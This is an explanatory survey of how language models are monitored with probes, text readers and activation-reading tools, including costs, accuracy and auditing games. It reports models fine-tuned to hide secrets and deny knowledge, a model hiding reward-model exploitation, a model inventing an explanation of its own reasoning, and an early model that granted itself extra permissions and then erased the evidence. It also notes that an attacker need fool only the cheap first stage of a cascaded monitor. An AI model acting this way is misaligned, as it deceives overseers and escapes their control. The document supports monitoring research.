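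The study probably underestimates how many labels a probe needs to outperform direct prompting, because the researchers spent little effort on the prompts and did not let GPT-4o reason before answering. McKenzie and colleagues optimised their prompts much more. They give this and the larger difference between their training and test data as reasons why their probes needed labels from the test sources to outperform prompting. A fine-tuned text reader might beat both probes and prompting. Tillman and Mossing mention a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, that matched or slightly exceeded their best results.

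### Ten positives or fewer

For a rare concept, negative examples are usually easy to find but positive ones are scarce. A company may have thousands of ordinary conversations but only three in which its model deceived a user. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether it is better to train a probe on all the negatives or on only as many negatives as positives. They used spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the scores, averaged over the five best probes.

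| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails (1,750 negatives in training) | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers (340 negatives in training) | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
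| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The simplified model above may explain why the gain is limited. With n⁺ positives and n⁻ negatives, the error in each weight has a variance of 1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻. Five of each give a variance of 0.4. Raising the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to about 0.2, as ten of each would. Under these assumptions, adding even unlimited negatives to a balanced set reduces the variance no more than doubling both classes would. The negatives also have to resemble those the probe will be used on, and the text-message results show little or no benefit when they don't.

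Tyagi and Heimersheim also gave GPT-4o mini the real spam emails and asked it to write more. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real ones did. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance declined, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Some of the generated emails were very similar, and the probes may have begun to learn GPT-4o mini's style. SAE probes kept improving, but the cosine probe got much worse, probably because a cluster of similar emails pulls the class average towards itself.

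Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and the researchers made it easier by keeping only emails that Gemma classified correctly when prompted with a few examples. Gemma's direct answers on these emails have an AUROC of 1 by construction, so no probe could outscore them. The experiment therefore can't show whether ten positives are enough to reach the crossover. The honesty data contain only questions the model had shown it knew the answer to. For a new and subtle kind of deception, a language model might not be able to write varied examples, and people might not be able to check them.

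### Labels written by a language model

When labels are scarce, researchers often have a language model write them, and the probe then learns to reproduce that model's judgments. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high stakes". GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so copying its mistakes would have raised a probe's score.

A student can still outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose again that an activation has one entry for risk (1 or −1) and one for medicine (3 or −3), but the training set now has equal numbers of all four combinations. One teacher mislabels a random quarter of the messages. Another also mislabels a quarter, because it labels every dangerous message harmless unless it involves medicine. The table shows the scores of difference-of-means probes trained on each teacher's labels.

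| Message | At risk? | Activation | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paracetamol message | Yes | (1, 3) | 1 | 13.3 |
| Smells gas, asks how to relight the boiler | Yes | (1, −3) | 1 | −10.7 |
| Asks about overdoses for a crime novel | No | (−1, 3) | −1 | 10.7 |
| Wants a lasagne recipe for eight | No | (−1, −3) | −1 | −13.3 |

Random errors move the class averages closer together, to (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), but the direction between them stays correct. With enough labels, the student ranks every message correctly, even though its teacher is right only 75% of the time. With systematic errors, the averages are (1, 3) and (−1/3, −1), so θ is (4/3, 4) and the novel scores higher than the gas leak. This student gets the novel wrong, although its teacher labelled it correctly. More labels from the same teacher would not help.

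Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, express the same point as a sum of two errors:

error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

P is the true probability of each label given the text, P_S is the teacher's estimate, P̂ is the student's, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. E is the average over possible training sets. More labels shrink only the second term, which measures how far the student is from the teacher.

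In the experiments, two Qwen2.5 models labelled the training texts for a RoBERTa classifier. The table compares the classifier's accuracy when trained on those labels with its accuracy when trained on reference labels.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from the 3B model | Labels from the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
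| Political positions | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |

Model-written labels were nearly as good as reference labels for film reviews and much worse for political positions. On the last two tasks, the language models that wrote the labels and the students trained on those labels both did poorly on the rarer classes, which suggests that the students learned the language models' errors. Students trained on model-written labels also stopped improving at a smaller training set size. The students were fine-tuned text readers. A linear probe can represent fewer distinctions, so it might learn fewer of these errors, but the experiments don't test this.

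Other work also suggests that the errors are not purely random. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) reports that labels from Llama-3-70B have about as many errors as artificially corrupted ones, but their accuracy varies more from class to class. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) derives conditions under which a student model can correct such errors. If the student learns from the teacher's single best guess, the correct label has to be more common than each wrong one by some margin, and the teacher needs the same margin to be right itself. The correct label only has to be the most common if the student learns from the teacher's two best guesses.

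A small number of human labels can raise accuracy substantially if they replace the right model labels. Lu and Smith had the 7B model label each text several times, with different examples in the prompt, and used human labels wherever its answers disagreed. Accuracy on political positions rose from 71.5% to 81.6%. Using human labels for the texts with the most uncertain predictions did not help on that task. Repeated labelling can't find an error that the teacher makes every time, such as the gas leak error.

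Labels written by a language model are safer when that model has information the probed model lacks. For SimpleQA, Tillman and Mossing gave a language model the answer key and had it grade GPT-4o's answers. The grader only had to compare each answer with the key, while GPT-4o had to supply the fact without it.

If a language model writes the texts as well as the labels, the texts may also differ from real ones. Checkervarty found that probes trained on real examples of one kind of conversation eventually reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on that kind. With generated examples, the median was 0.84 for instruction following, and adding more generated examples of the same kind did not close the gap. More examples can even make a probe worse. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the training conversations from little more than a definition of instruction following, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.778 with 80 conversations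 to 0.712 with 590. Giving Llama a description of the kinds of conversation in the test data raised the AUROC with 590 conversations to 0.879.

### Testing with few positives

A rare concept limits testing as well as training. If a probe's true recall is p and the test set has n positives, the standard error of the measured recall is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a probe has a true recall of 0.8 and is tested on 10 held-out positives, the standard error of its measured recall is √(0.8 × 0.2/10), or about 0.13. Such a probe would catch all ten about 11% of the time and six or fewer about 12% of the time. Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure how well probes trained on a handful of positives performed because they had many more positives for a balanced test set.

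Locating the crossover takes even more positives, because it means comparing two uncertain scores. Suppose the probe's true recall is 0.8, the prompted model's is 0.7, and their errors are independent. With 10 positives, the standard error of the difference is √((0.16 + 0.21)/10), or about 0.19, nearly twice the difference. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 150 positives, so a team may need more positives to show that a probe beats the prompted model than to train one that does. Cross-validation helps only a little. If a team has 20 known positives and holds out half for testing, the standard error of the probe's recall is 0.13. Testing on all 20 in turn lowers it to about 0.09 at best.

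## What each method costs to train and run

A team pays to get labels, train a detector, run it on each message, and redo the work when developers replace the target model.

Suppose a team has M target models and checks Q messages in total, each for all N concepts. The total cost of a method is the sum of its row:

| Method | Labels | Training | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | N · L | M · N · t | Q · N · p |
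| Prompted text reader | 0 | 0 | Q · N · r |
| Activation Oracle | 0 | M · A | Q · N · a |

L is the cost of the labels for one concept, t is the cost of training one probe, and A is the cost of training one oracle. The costs of a single check are p, r and a. The table leaves out the cost of test labels, which every method needs. It also assumes that labels made for one target can be reused for the next. This is true of labels that describe the text, such as "user at risk", but not of labels that describe the target's behaviour, such as whether it lied.

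### Operations for one message

A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B computes a weighted sum over the 8,192 entries of an activation, which takes 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token. A language model uses nearly every weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a reader with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion operations per token. For the 60-token paracetamol message, the probe performs about a million operations and the reader about 8.4 trillion.

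The reader also has to process its instructions. If these take 40 tokens, the total rises to 14 trillion operations. If the reader also writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the total rises to 56 trillion.

The per-token figures come from McKenzie and colleagues. Their headline ratio of about a million to one fits a reader with 8 billion weights, while for one with 70 billion the ratio is about 8.5 million. Their full formula for the larger reader has a second term, for the part of attention that grows with the square of the text's length S:

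operations ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ · S + 1.3 × 10⁶ · S²

They drop this term because it adds less than 4% to the compute needed for their texts, which have at most 4,000 tokens. The term equals the first at about 107,000 tokens and is about eight times as large at 900,000. A reader's disadvantage therefore grows with very long prompts.

All of this assumes that the target's activations take no extra compute, because the target computes them anyway when it replies. A team that has stored only transcripts has to run the target again. A probe at layer 31 needs only the first 31 of 80 layers, but running them takes about 54 billion operations per token, more than three times as many as an 8-billion-weight text reader uses. Saving the activations avoids the rerun. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million 60-token messages fill about a terabyte. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 GB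 of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month.

Neither option is open to a team that uses a closed commercial model, which it can monitor only with a text reader.

### The break-even point

With one target model, probes and a text reader cost the same when N(L + t) + QNp = QNr. The number of concepts cancels out, and the break-even number of messages is

Q* = (L + t) / (r − p)

Suppose, using invented prices, that a concept needs 500 labels at 50 cents each, training the probe costs $10, and the reader costs $1 per million tokens. Building the probe then costs $260. The paracetamol message and its instructions take 100 tokens, so each check costs $0.0001 with the reader and practically nothing with the probe. The probe breaks even after 2.6 million messages. A service with a million conversations a day would reach that number in under three days, but the reader is cheaper for an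 auditor with only twenty questions.

Transcript length and the price of labels vary a great deal in practice. With transcripts of 4,000 tokens, a check costs $0.00404 and the probe breaks even after about 64,000 checks. If a language model writes 8,000 labels at a tenth of a cent each, the upfront cost drops to $18, and the probe breaks even after 180,000 checks even with short messages.

A probe and a fine-tuned language model can take about the same time to train. McKenzie and colleagues needed up to two hours on one A100 processor to train a probe from saved activations, and about two hours on a faster H100 to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B as a text reader. The whole project cost more than either training run, at about $7,000 for computing, including failed experiments and debugging.

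### Checking many concepts at once

The calculation so far assumes that the reader processes the transcript again for every concept. If the questions come after the transcript, the reader can process the transcript once, save the intermediate results and reuse them for each question. For a transcript of S tokens and N questions of q tokens each, this reduces the number of tokens processed from N(S + q) to S + Nq. If the reader is the target model, it may be able to reuse the intermediate results from the pass that produced the reply, which leaves only the Nq question tokens to process. The table assumes 40 tokens per question.

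| Transcript | Concepts | Separate runs | Shared reading | Continuing the target's own pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens | 1 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 60 tokens | 100 | 10,000 | 4,060 | 4,000 |
| 4,000 tokens | 1 | 4,040 | 4,040 | 40 |
| 4,000 tokens | 100 | 404,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

Sharing a long transcript across checks for 100 concepts cuts the reader's work by a factor of 50. Each check costs $0.00008 instead of $0.00404, so probes break even at 3.25 million transcripts rather than 64,000. Running a hundred probes on the same transcript still takes less compute than the reader uses on a single token, but a team with moderate traffic may not save enough to cover the cost of a hundred sets of labels.

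Sharing may reduce accuracy slightly because the model processes the transcript before the question. Question-last templates slightly reduced accuracy in the GPT-4o study. McKenzie and colleagues considered asking the question at the end of the original conversation but didn't test the effect on results.

### Accuracy at a millionth of the compute

The high-stakes study shows how much accuracy a team gives up by using a detector that needs little compute. McKenzie and colleagues trained their detectors on synthetic messages and tested them on 6,461 transcripts from six other sources: chatbot conversations, tool-use sessions, medical records, doctor-patient dialogues, mental-health texts, and prompts written to provoke harmful replies. They set aside part of the data from four sources for choosing prompts and probe designs, and used the mental-health texts and harmful-reply prompts only for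 the final test.

The best probes had mean AUROCs above 0.91. They outscored every reader with one billion weights, prompted Llama-3.1-8B, and both prompted and fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B. Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, prompted Gemma-3-27B and prompted Llama-3.3-70B scored higher than the probes. So the probes roughly match readers with 8 to 12 billion weights while using about a millionth of the compute.

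The win over the fine-tuned Gemma is weaker evidence than the others, because Gemma's results varied a lot between training runs and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that they had not found good settings for it. They also gave the probes extra training on texts from the test sources but did not try this with the fine-tuned readers, which might have gained as much. The match is in AUROC, not in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

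### A probe first, then a reader

A probe that raises too many false alarms can still be useful for selecting which messages to send to a text reader. McKenzie and colleagues rank all messages by probe score, send the reader the k% closest to the median, and average the probe's and reader's scores for those messages. The rest keep their probe scores.

For nearly every reader tested, combining it with the probe was more accurate than using either alone. Even a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which is less accurate than the probe, improved the result, so the two must make different mistakes. Sending 40% of the messages to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was as accurate as sending it all of them. The exception was the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, whose best score did not improve when the probe was added, although the pair came close to that score with much less compute.

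The routing rule depends on the make-up of the test sets, which are half high-stakes by design, so the median message is near the border between the classes. In a service where one conversation in a thousand involves a user at risk, the median message is harmless. With k = 10, the reader would receive messages between the 45th and 55th percentiles, while a reasonable probe would score most messages from at-risk users far above that range. A deployed system would do better to send the reader everything above a low threshold. McKenzie and colleagues note that their probes catch far more cases at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which is acceptable when a false alarm only triggers a second check. At a 20% rate, the reader would receive about a fifth of the traffic.

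### Reusing more of the target's work

A linear probe reuses the target's computation and adds almost none of its own. Other methods add more computation than a probe but less than a separate reader. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several of these methods at Anthropic. They trained each classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to recognise prompts that seek information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 that human attackers had used to obtain harmful replies.

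They tested three kinds of linear probe. One averages the activations over all tokens. Another, the moving-average probe, scores each token and keeps a running value:

new value = 0.5 × score of this token + 0.5 × old value

The prompt's score is the highest running value. If a 1,000-token prompt has two consecutive tokens that score 1 and all others score 0, the running value rises to 0.5 and then 0.75, so the prompt scores 0.75. A plain average of the token scores would be 0.002. The third kind, the suffix probe, is a prompted probe with a question about biological harm at the end of the prompt.

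The variant that uses the most compute retrains a copy of the target's final layer to answer that question. The original final layer and the copy both use the target's other layers, which are unchanged. The table shows each classifier's compute as a share of the target's and compares it with that of standalone text classifiers from the same model family.

| Classifier | Added compute | Accuracy |
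|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.1%* | Below the smallest standalone classifier (0.6%) |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1%* | Between standalone classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between standalone classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | Slightly above a standalone classifier costing 25% |

Anthropic keeps the target model's architecture confidential, so the figures with asterisks are only illustrative. The often-quoted 25% overhead is for the standalone classifier. The retrained layer performs slightly better with about a sixth of that overhead. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve performance further.

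The probes look weaker here than in the high-stakes study, where they matched readers with 11% to 17% of the target's weights. One reason may be that accuracy is measured only at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. McKenzie and colleagues' probes also compared poorly with text readers at low false-positive rates.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested these classifiers as the first of two stages. The first stage dismisses every prompt below a threshold, and a fully trained classifier as large as the target judges the rest. Since nearly all real traffic is harmless, the cost is

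cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that get past the first stage. If f is 5%, a moving-average probe gives a total of 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the target's compute, and a retrained layer gives 9.25%. Both arrangements cut the cost of the large classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. Where the budget was below 5%, the moving-average probe was the better first stage. In some settings the pair was slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, as in the Gemini study, because the first stage removed false alarms that the second would have raised.

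The second stage runs only on what the first flags, so if the first catches 95% of attacks, the system can't catch more than 95%. An attacker also has to fool only the first classifier, which uses less compute. Averaging the scores partly avoids this weakness. Cunningham and colleagues did not have anyone attack these classifiers directly, and the attacks in their test data were aimed at other models and defences. The standalone classifiers might also have done better with longer training, which would narrow the gap.

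Checks can also delay the reply in a live service. A probe that scores the prompt adds practically no delay, while a suffix question or a retrained layer requires extra computation on the target. When the monitor checks the reply, a probe or retrained layer can score it as the target generates it, while a standalone classifier is at least one step behind.

### Training and running activation readers

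Training an Activation Oracle on a million examples took Karvonen and colleagues 10 hours on an H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on an H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. A probe takes far less compute to train. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gives lower bounds of 72 processor-hours for training an activation reader on Llama 3 and one hour for a logistic-regression probe.

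At a hypothetical $3 an hour, training the oracle for Llama-3.3-70B costs $270, about the same as the labels for one probe in the earlier example. Probes for 20 concepts would cost $5,200 upfront, so the oracle saves $4,930. Each question to the oracle costs about as much as a question to a text reader, because the oracle processes one placeholder for every activation and then the question. At $0.0001 per question and 20 questions per message, running the oracle uses up the saving after about 2.5 million messages. A prompted text reader of the same size costs about the same to run and nothing to train, so paying for an oracle makes sense only if a team expects it to find something in the activations that the transcript doesn't reveal.

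An NLA costs more to train and to run. Its training uses reinforcement learning on two copies of the target. Anthropic reports that the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, and the published verbalisers for open models write about 130. At that rate, the 60-token paracetamol message would produce 7,800 tokens of description, and a 4,000-token transcript would produce 520,000. At $1 per million tokens, describing the transcript would cost 52 cents, compared with 0.4 cents for asking a text reader one question. Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for describing every token of a long transcript and for large-scale monitoring during training.

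Describing a transcript takes the same amount of compute however many concepts an auditor wants to check. The auditor can search one set of descriptions for a hundred problems, including ones nobody had thought of when the verbaliser wrote the descriptions.

### Averaging activations over windows

Describing an average of neighbouring activations takes less compute than describing each one. Bazzani and Mossing scale each activation to length 1, then average over windows of tokens. With 16-token windows, a 4,000-token transcript needs 250 descriptions instead of 4,000.

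Averaging dilutes a feature that is present at only one token, as mean pooling does in a probe. A feature present at every token in the window keeps its full strength, while unrelated content that varies from token to token partly cancels out.

Bazzani and Mossing found both effects. In models that hide a secret word, the NLA revealed the word mainly at the start of the reply, and its success fell steadily as the windows got wider. In another test, Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. The made-up passage covers many tokens, and each is about equally likely to produce a description that mentions the fabrication. Wider windows helped until they were longer than the passage, after which success declined. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers don't use this test to compare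 versions of the NLA.

The researchers also trained an NLA on a mix of single activations (75% of examples) and averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens. When reading averages over many tokens, it was better than an NLA trained only on single activations at finding secret words and describing concepts they had inserted. It did about as well on most tests with single activations, so the extra training doesn't seem to have reduced its accuracy much there.

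### Choosing which positions to read

The alternative is to describe only some of the activations. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, described all 4.7 million positions in four sets of transcripts and had a language model judge whether each description was about the threat an auditor would look for. Two sets contain prompt injections, instructions placed in a text to divert a model from its task. A third, Liars' Bench, contains lies, and the fourth comes from models with a secret word.

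The researchers then tried to predict the useful positions in advance. They tested thirteen measurements from the target's computation, such as its uncertainty about the next token, against a simple classifier that uses only a token's position in the conversation and whether it belongs to the user, the reply or the formatting. The classifier had a higher AUROC than the best single measurement in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and model, and it doesn't require running the target.

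The table shows an auditor's success rate when reading only 5% of the positions, as a share of the success rate when reading all of them. Success means finding at least one description about the threat, except in the last column, where it means finding at least three.

| Transcripts | Chosen by structure | Chosen at random | Chosen by structure, three required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
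| Tensor Trust (prompt injection) | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Liars' Bench | 81.3% | – | – |

Tensor Trust doesn't really test selection, because most of its descriptions count as successes wherever one looks. Its prompts tell the model to guard an access code, so descriptions mention the threat even without an attack. Liars' Bench loses the most, and Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to evidence being spread over the whole conversation. The last column matters because a single description may be wrong. An auditor who wants three descriptions that agree loses about a fifth of the successes on OpenPromptInjection and over two-fifths on the secret words.

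These savings may shrink in practice. The classifier learned from transcripts in which the NLA had described every position. The threat also appears in a predictable part of the conversation in each dataset, and a new kind of threat might appear somewhere else. The transcripts are short, with medians between 74 and 264 tokens, so 5% is about 4 to 13 descriptions. Torrielli and colleagues did not test long transcripts from AI agents, where the savings would matter most.

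### Moving to a new target model

When a developer replaces the target model, a prompted text reader needs no new training, but a team has to refit its probes because the entries of the new model's activations mean different things. If the labels describe the texts, the team can keep them, run the texts through the new model, choose a layer again and fit the weights. Running 8,000 texts through the new model takes no more compute than having it read 8,000 messages. Labels that describe the target's behaviour may have to be redone, because the new model may behave differently on the same texts.

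An activation reader can often be used on a fine-tuned copy of its original target without retraining. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle once and used it on altered copies of the same model. Torrielli and colleagues did the same with published NLA verbalisers on twelve copies, each trained to hide one of three words. The descriptions named the right word at 14% to 27% of positions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) instead trains a separate oracle for each fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B, and reports about 18 hours on an A100 for each, which would be about 216 hours for twelve copies.

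A new architecture can also break the training recipe. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes building an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, in which three-quarters of the layers that combine information across tokens don't use ordinary attention. The original code attaches the oracle's add-on weights to parts of the model by name. It missed these layers because their parts have different names, so training stalled at too high an error. With this fixed and one other change made, training took about 36 hours on a B200.

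Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, try to avoid repeating the work for each model. They connect several models to a shared 3,072-dimensional space. Each model has an encoder that maps its activations into this space and a decoder that maps them back. They train the shared space on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, by running the same texts through all of them and pulling the encoded activations for each text together, and then freeze it. To add a model, they fit only its encoder and decoder on unlabelled text, and activations from about 10,000 positions are enough.

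A probe trained in the shared space works on any connected model. Kim and colleagues trained one for each of nine properties on the four original models, then applied them unchanged to a fifth, OLMo-2-7B. The mean AUROC was 0.959, compared with 0.966 on the original four. The loss was uneven. The social bias probe scored 0.853 on OLMo and at least 0.956 on the other four models. Several of the tests are also easy. The toxicity probe, for example, has to separate toxic online comments from news articles, which differ in much more than toxicity. A subtle concept such as risk to the user might transfer less well.

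The same connection lets an existing NLA describe a new model's activations. The new model's encoder maps an activation into the shared space, and the decoder of the NLA's original target maps it into the form the verbaliser takes as input. To measure how much information survives this mapping, Kim and colleagues had a text classifier identify which of the nine properties a description came from. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time for the NLA's original target and 84.9% of the time for OLMo.

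With a shared space, a team trains one set of N probes and M encoder-decoder pairs instead of fitting every probe on every target (M · N · t in the formula). This saves little if the team already has reusable labels, since refitting a probe takes little compute. The saving is much larger for an NLA, where a small fit on unlabelled text replaces reinforcement learning on two copies of the new model.

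This works only for models whose activations are similar enough. Before training, Kim and colleagues tested how well a simple linear map could match each candidate's activations to those of a reference model. Candidates either passed with at least 90% correct matches or failed with at most 5%, and the study covers only those that passed. The largest of these has about 15 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the method would work for the much larger models that companies deploy.

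## Finding concepts nobody has labelled

A probe is limited to detection, which means checking for a concept that somebody has already named. Discovery is the earlier step of finding that a model has a habit or belief nobody was looking for.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe such a discovery by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to treat an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. Descriptions from an NLA revealed this and led the researchers to faulty training data, which paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. A probe for whether the model takes the user to be Russian might have flagged the same conversations, but nobody had a reason to build one.

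Activation readers are one of several ways to discover unlabelled concepts. An auditor can also use SAE features, which need no labels either, ask the target model directly what it is hiding, or give its transcripts to a text reader.

### The argument for general readers

*Building Better Activation Oracles* places oracles, Predictive Concept Decoders and NLAs in scalable end-to-end interpretability, a research programme that Jacob Steinhardt set out in December 2025. Steinhardt also worked on Predictive Concept Decoders, and Huang and colleagues give the reasoning behind them. Explaining a network by hand takes too much work, and ready-made language models have no special skill at it. But researchers can check a prediction of what a model will do against what it then does, so they can train a reader on a very large number of predictions without labelling anything. The reader should have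 to learn what activations mean in order to predict well.

The case for using such a reader for discovery rests on three premises:

1. Auditors have to ask open questions, such as what a model is hiding, and can't turn them into labelled concepts in advance.
2. A reader can answer a new question without labels made for that question.
3. Larger and more varied training makes a reader better at questions in general, whereas more labels improve only one probe.

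The conclusion also requires a way to tell the reader's true answers from its false ones. A team can measure a probe's errors on labelled examples, but a newly discovered concept has none, so the team can't tell a real finding from an invented one without checking it by other means.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers fine-tune a model to hide a fact or behaviour, then test whether a method can uncover it. Because they know what is hidden, they can score the result.

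Karvonen and colleagues used three tasks in which a model keeps a secret. Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B each hide a word. Other copies of Gemma answer as if they know the user's gender but deny knowing it. A version of Llama-3.3-70B follows an instruction given in base64, a standard way of encoding text, without revealing the instruction. The researchers told each model to reveal its secret, collected its activations over that prompt and asked the oracle one question, such as what the secret word was.

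A fourth game uses six models that the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary chat and harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle receives the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over the start of a harmless request for a joke. An agent based on GPT-5 gets ten of the oracle's answers, can question both models, and then guesses what the fine-tuning was about. A judge grades the guess from 1 to 5.

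| Hidden in the target | Activation Oracle | Best earlier method using activations |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word | 21% | 4% |
| An encoded instruction | 59% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful advice | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

The best earlier methods for the word and the instruction were based on the logit lens, which converts an activation directly into the words it makes most likely. The oracle also beat the earlier activation-based methods at identifying the user's gender.

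The tie on harmful advice is weak evidence about which method is better. A grade of 2 means the agent named the right field, and higher grades require it to notice that something is wrong with the model. Only one of the six models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a significant rate (18%), so 2 was close to the best possible grade.

A method that uses no activations begins a user message with words like "The secret is" and lets the target complete the message. It did best on one of the three games about secrets and worse than the oracle on the other two, but it takes so little work that an auditor should try it first.

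The premise about labels held up fairly well. Karvonen and colleagues used the oracle on the fine-tuned models without further training, while the earlier methods for extracting secrets needed hand-tuned procedures of up to four steps. The oracle had a small advantage, though, because the researchers wrote two questions for each of these games and kept the one that worked better on a validation set. A real auditor would not have such a set.

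But most of the questions were not open enough to support the argument. Asking for the secret word reveals that there is a secret and that it is a word. The gender question offered only two possible answers. The game about harmful advice was the only one with an open question, which asked the oracle to describe what was happening in the text, and there the oracle tied rather than won.

The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. The 21% score is for models whose fine-tuning data were 90% general chat. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* used a different target model, Qwen3-8B, and five words. On models fine-tuned only on the word game, its standard oracle named the word 94% of the time, partly from activations over replies where the model was giving hints.

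### Jailbreaks, hints and dates

Huang and colleagues tested their decoder on behaviour that the target, Llama-3.1-8B, often fails to report. In one test, they disguised 50 harmful requests in three ways, for example as part of a dream, and kept the prompts that got Llama to comply. They asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. On the dream prompts, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50% of the time. Every other method, including asking Llama itself, scored below 30%.

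In another test, they asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th, and put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, its answers tended to describe a clever, made-up method. The decoder's answers mentioned the shortcut much more often, as did those of a LatentQA model. In a third test, they added a direction for a concept such as denim to the activations over the message "Hi." The decoder named the concept far more often than LatentQA or Llama did.

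Llama-3.1-8B is a weak baseline in the first two tests. The disguised prompts still contain the harmful request, and the maths prompts contain the shortcut, so a stronger model reading the same prompts might find both. Only the injected concepts are absent from the prompt.

A case about arithmetic is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts were active in Llama, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Dates are a plausible source of the error, because 9/11 comes after 9/9 in a calendar. Other researchers had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which supports the decoder's answer to a fairly open question. However, Huang and colleagues knew about that experiment when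 they chose the example.

### NLAs in audits before release

An NLA doesn't need a question, so it suits problems that nobody has thought to ask about. Šekrst and Geld describe an auditing game in which a model exploits biases in its reward model (the automated system that scores answers during training) and hides this. An auditing agent with an NLA found the root cause without access to the training data, which auditors with earlier tools such as SAEs had not managed to do.

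Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs are now common in pre-release model audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, also an Anthropic model, devised a way to give itself extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

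These cases show that auditors find NLAs useful, but because they are all successes, they don't show how often NLAs produce false leads. In the Mythos case, an auditor could find the exploit and the clean-up in a full record of the model's actions. The NLA added the motive, which is much harder to check.

Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test with known answers. They gave Qwen3-8B either a text or an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations from that text, then asked it for the author's age group, the author's native language or the period when the text was written. With almost all 32 phrasings, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. Its activations therefore contained knowledge that it failed to use when it answered from the text.

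Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor who wants to know something about the author could have a stronger model read the text. The NLA is more useful for finding out what Qwen represents internally about the author.

### Invention and vagueness

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Arya Jakkli and colleagues tested the published oracles for Qwen3 models. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and requests for more detail produced confident but invented specifics. In one test, an oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target had written anything, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In another, it could not identify what the target was confused about in a logic puzzle with missing information.

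For the paracetamol message, a vague answer would be "the model is considering the user's situation and how best to respond". This is true of nearly every message a chatbot receives, so it gives an auditor nothing to investigate. An invented answer, such as that the user has taken sleeping pills, can lead the auditor to work for days on a problem that doesn't exist.

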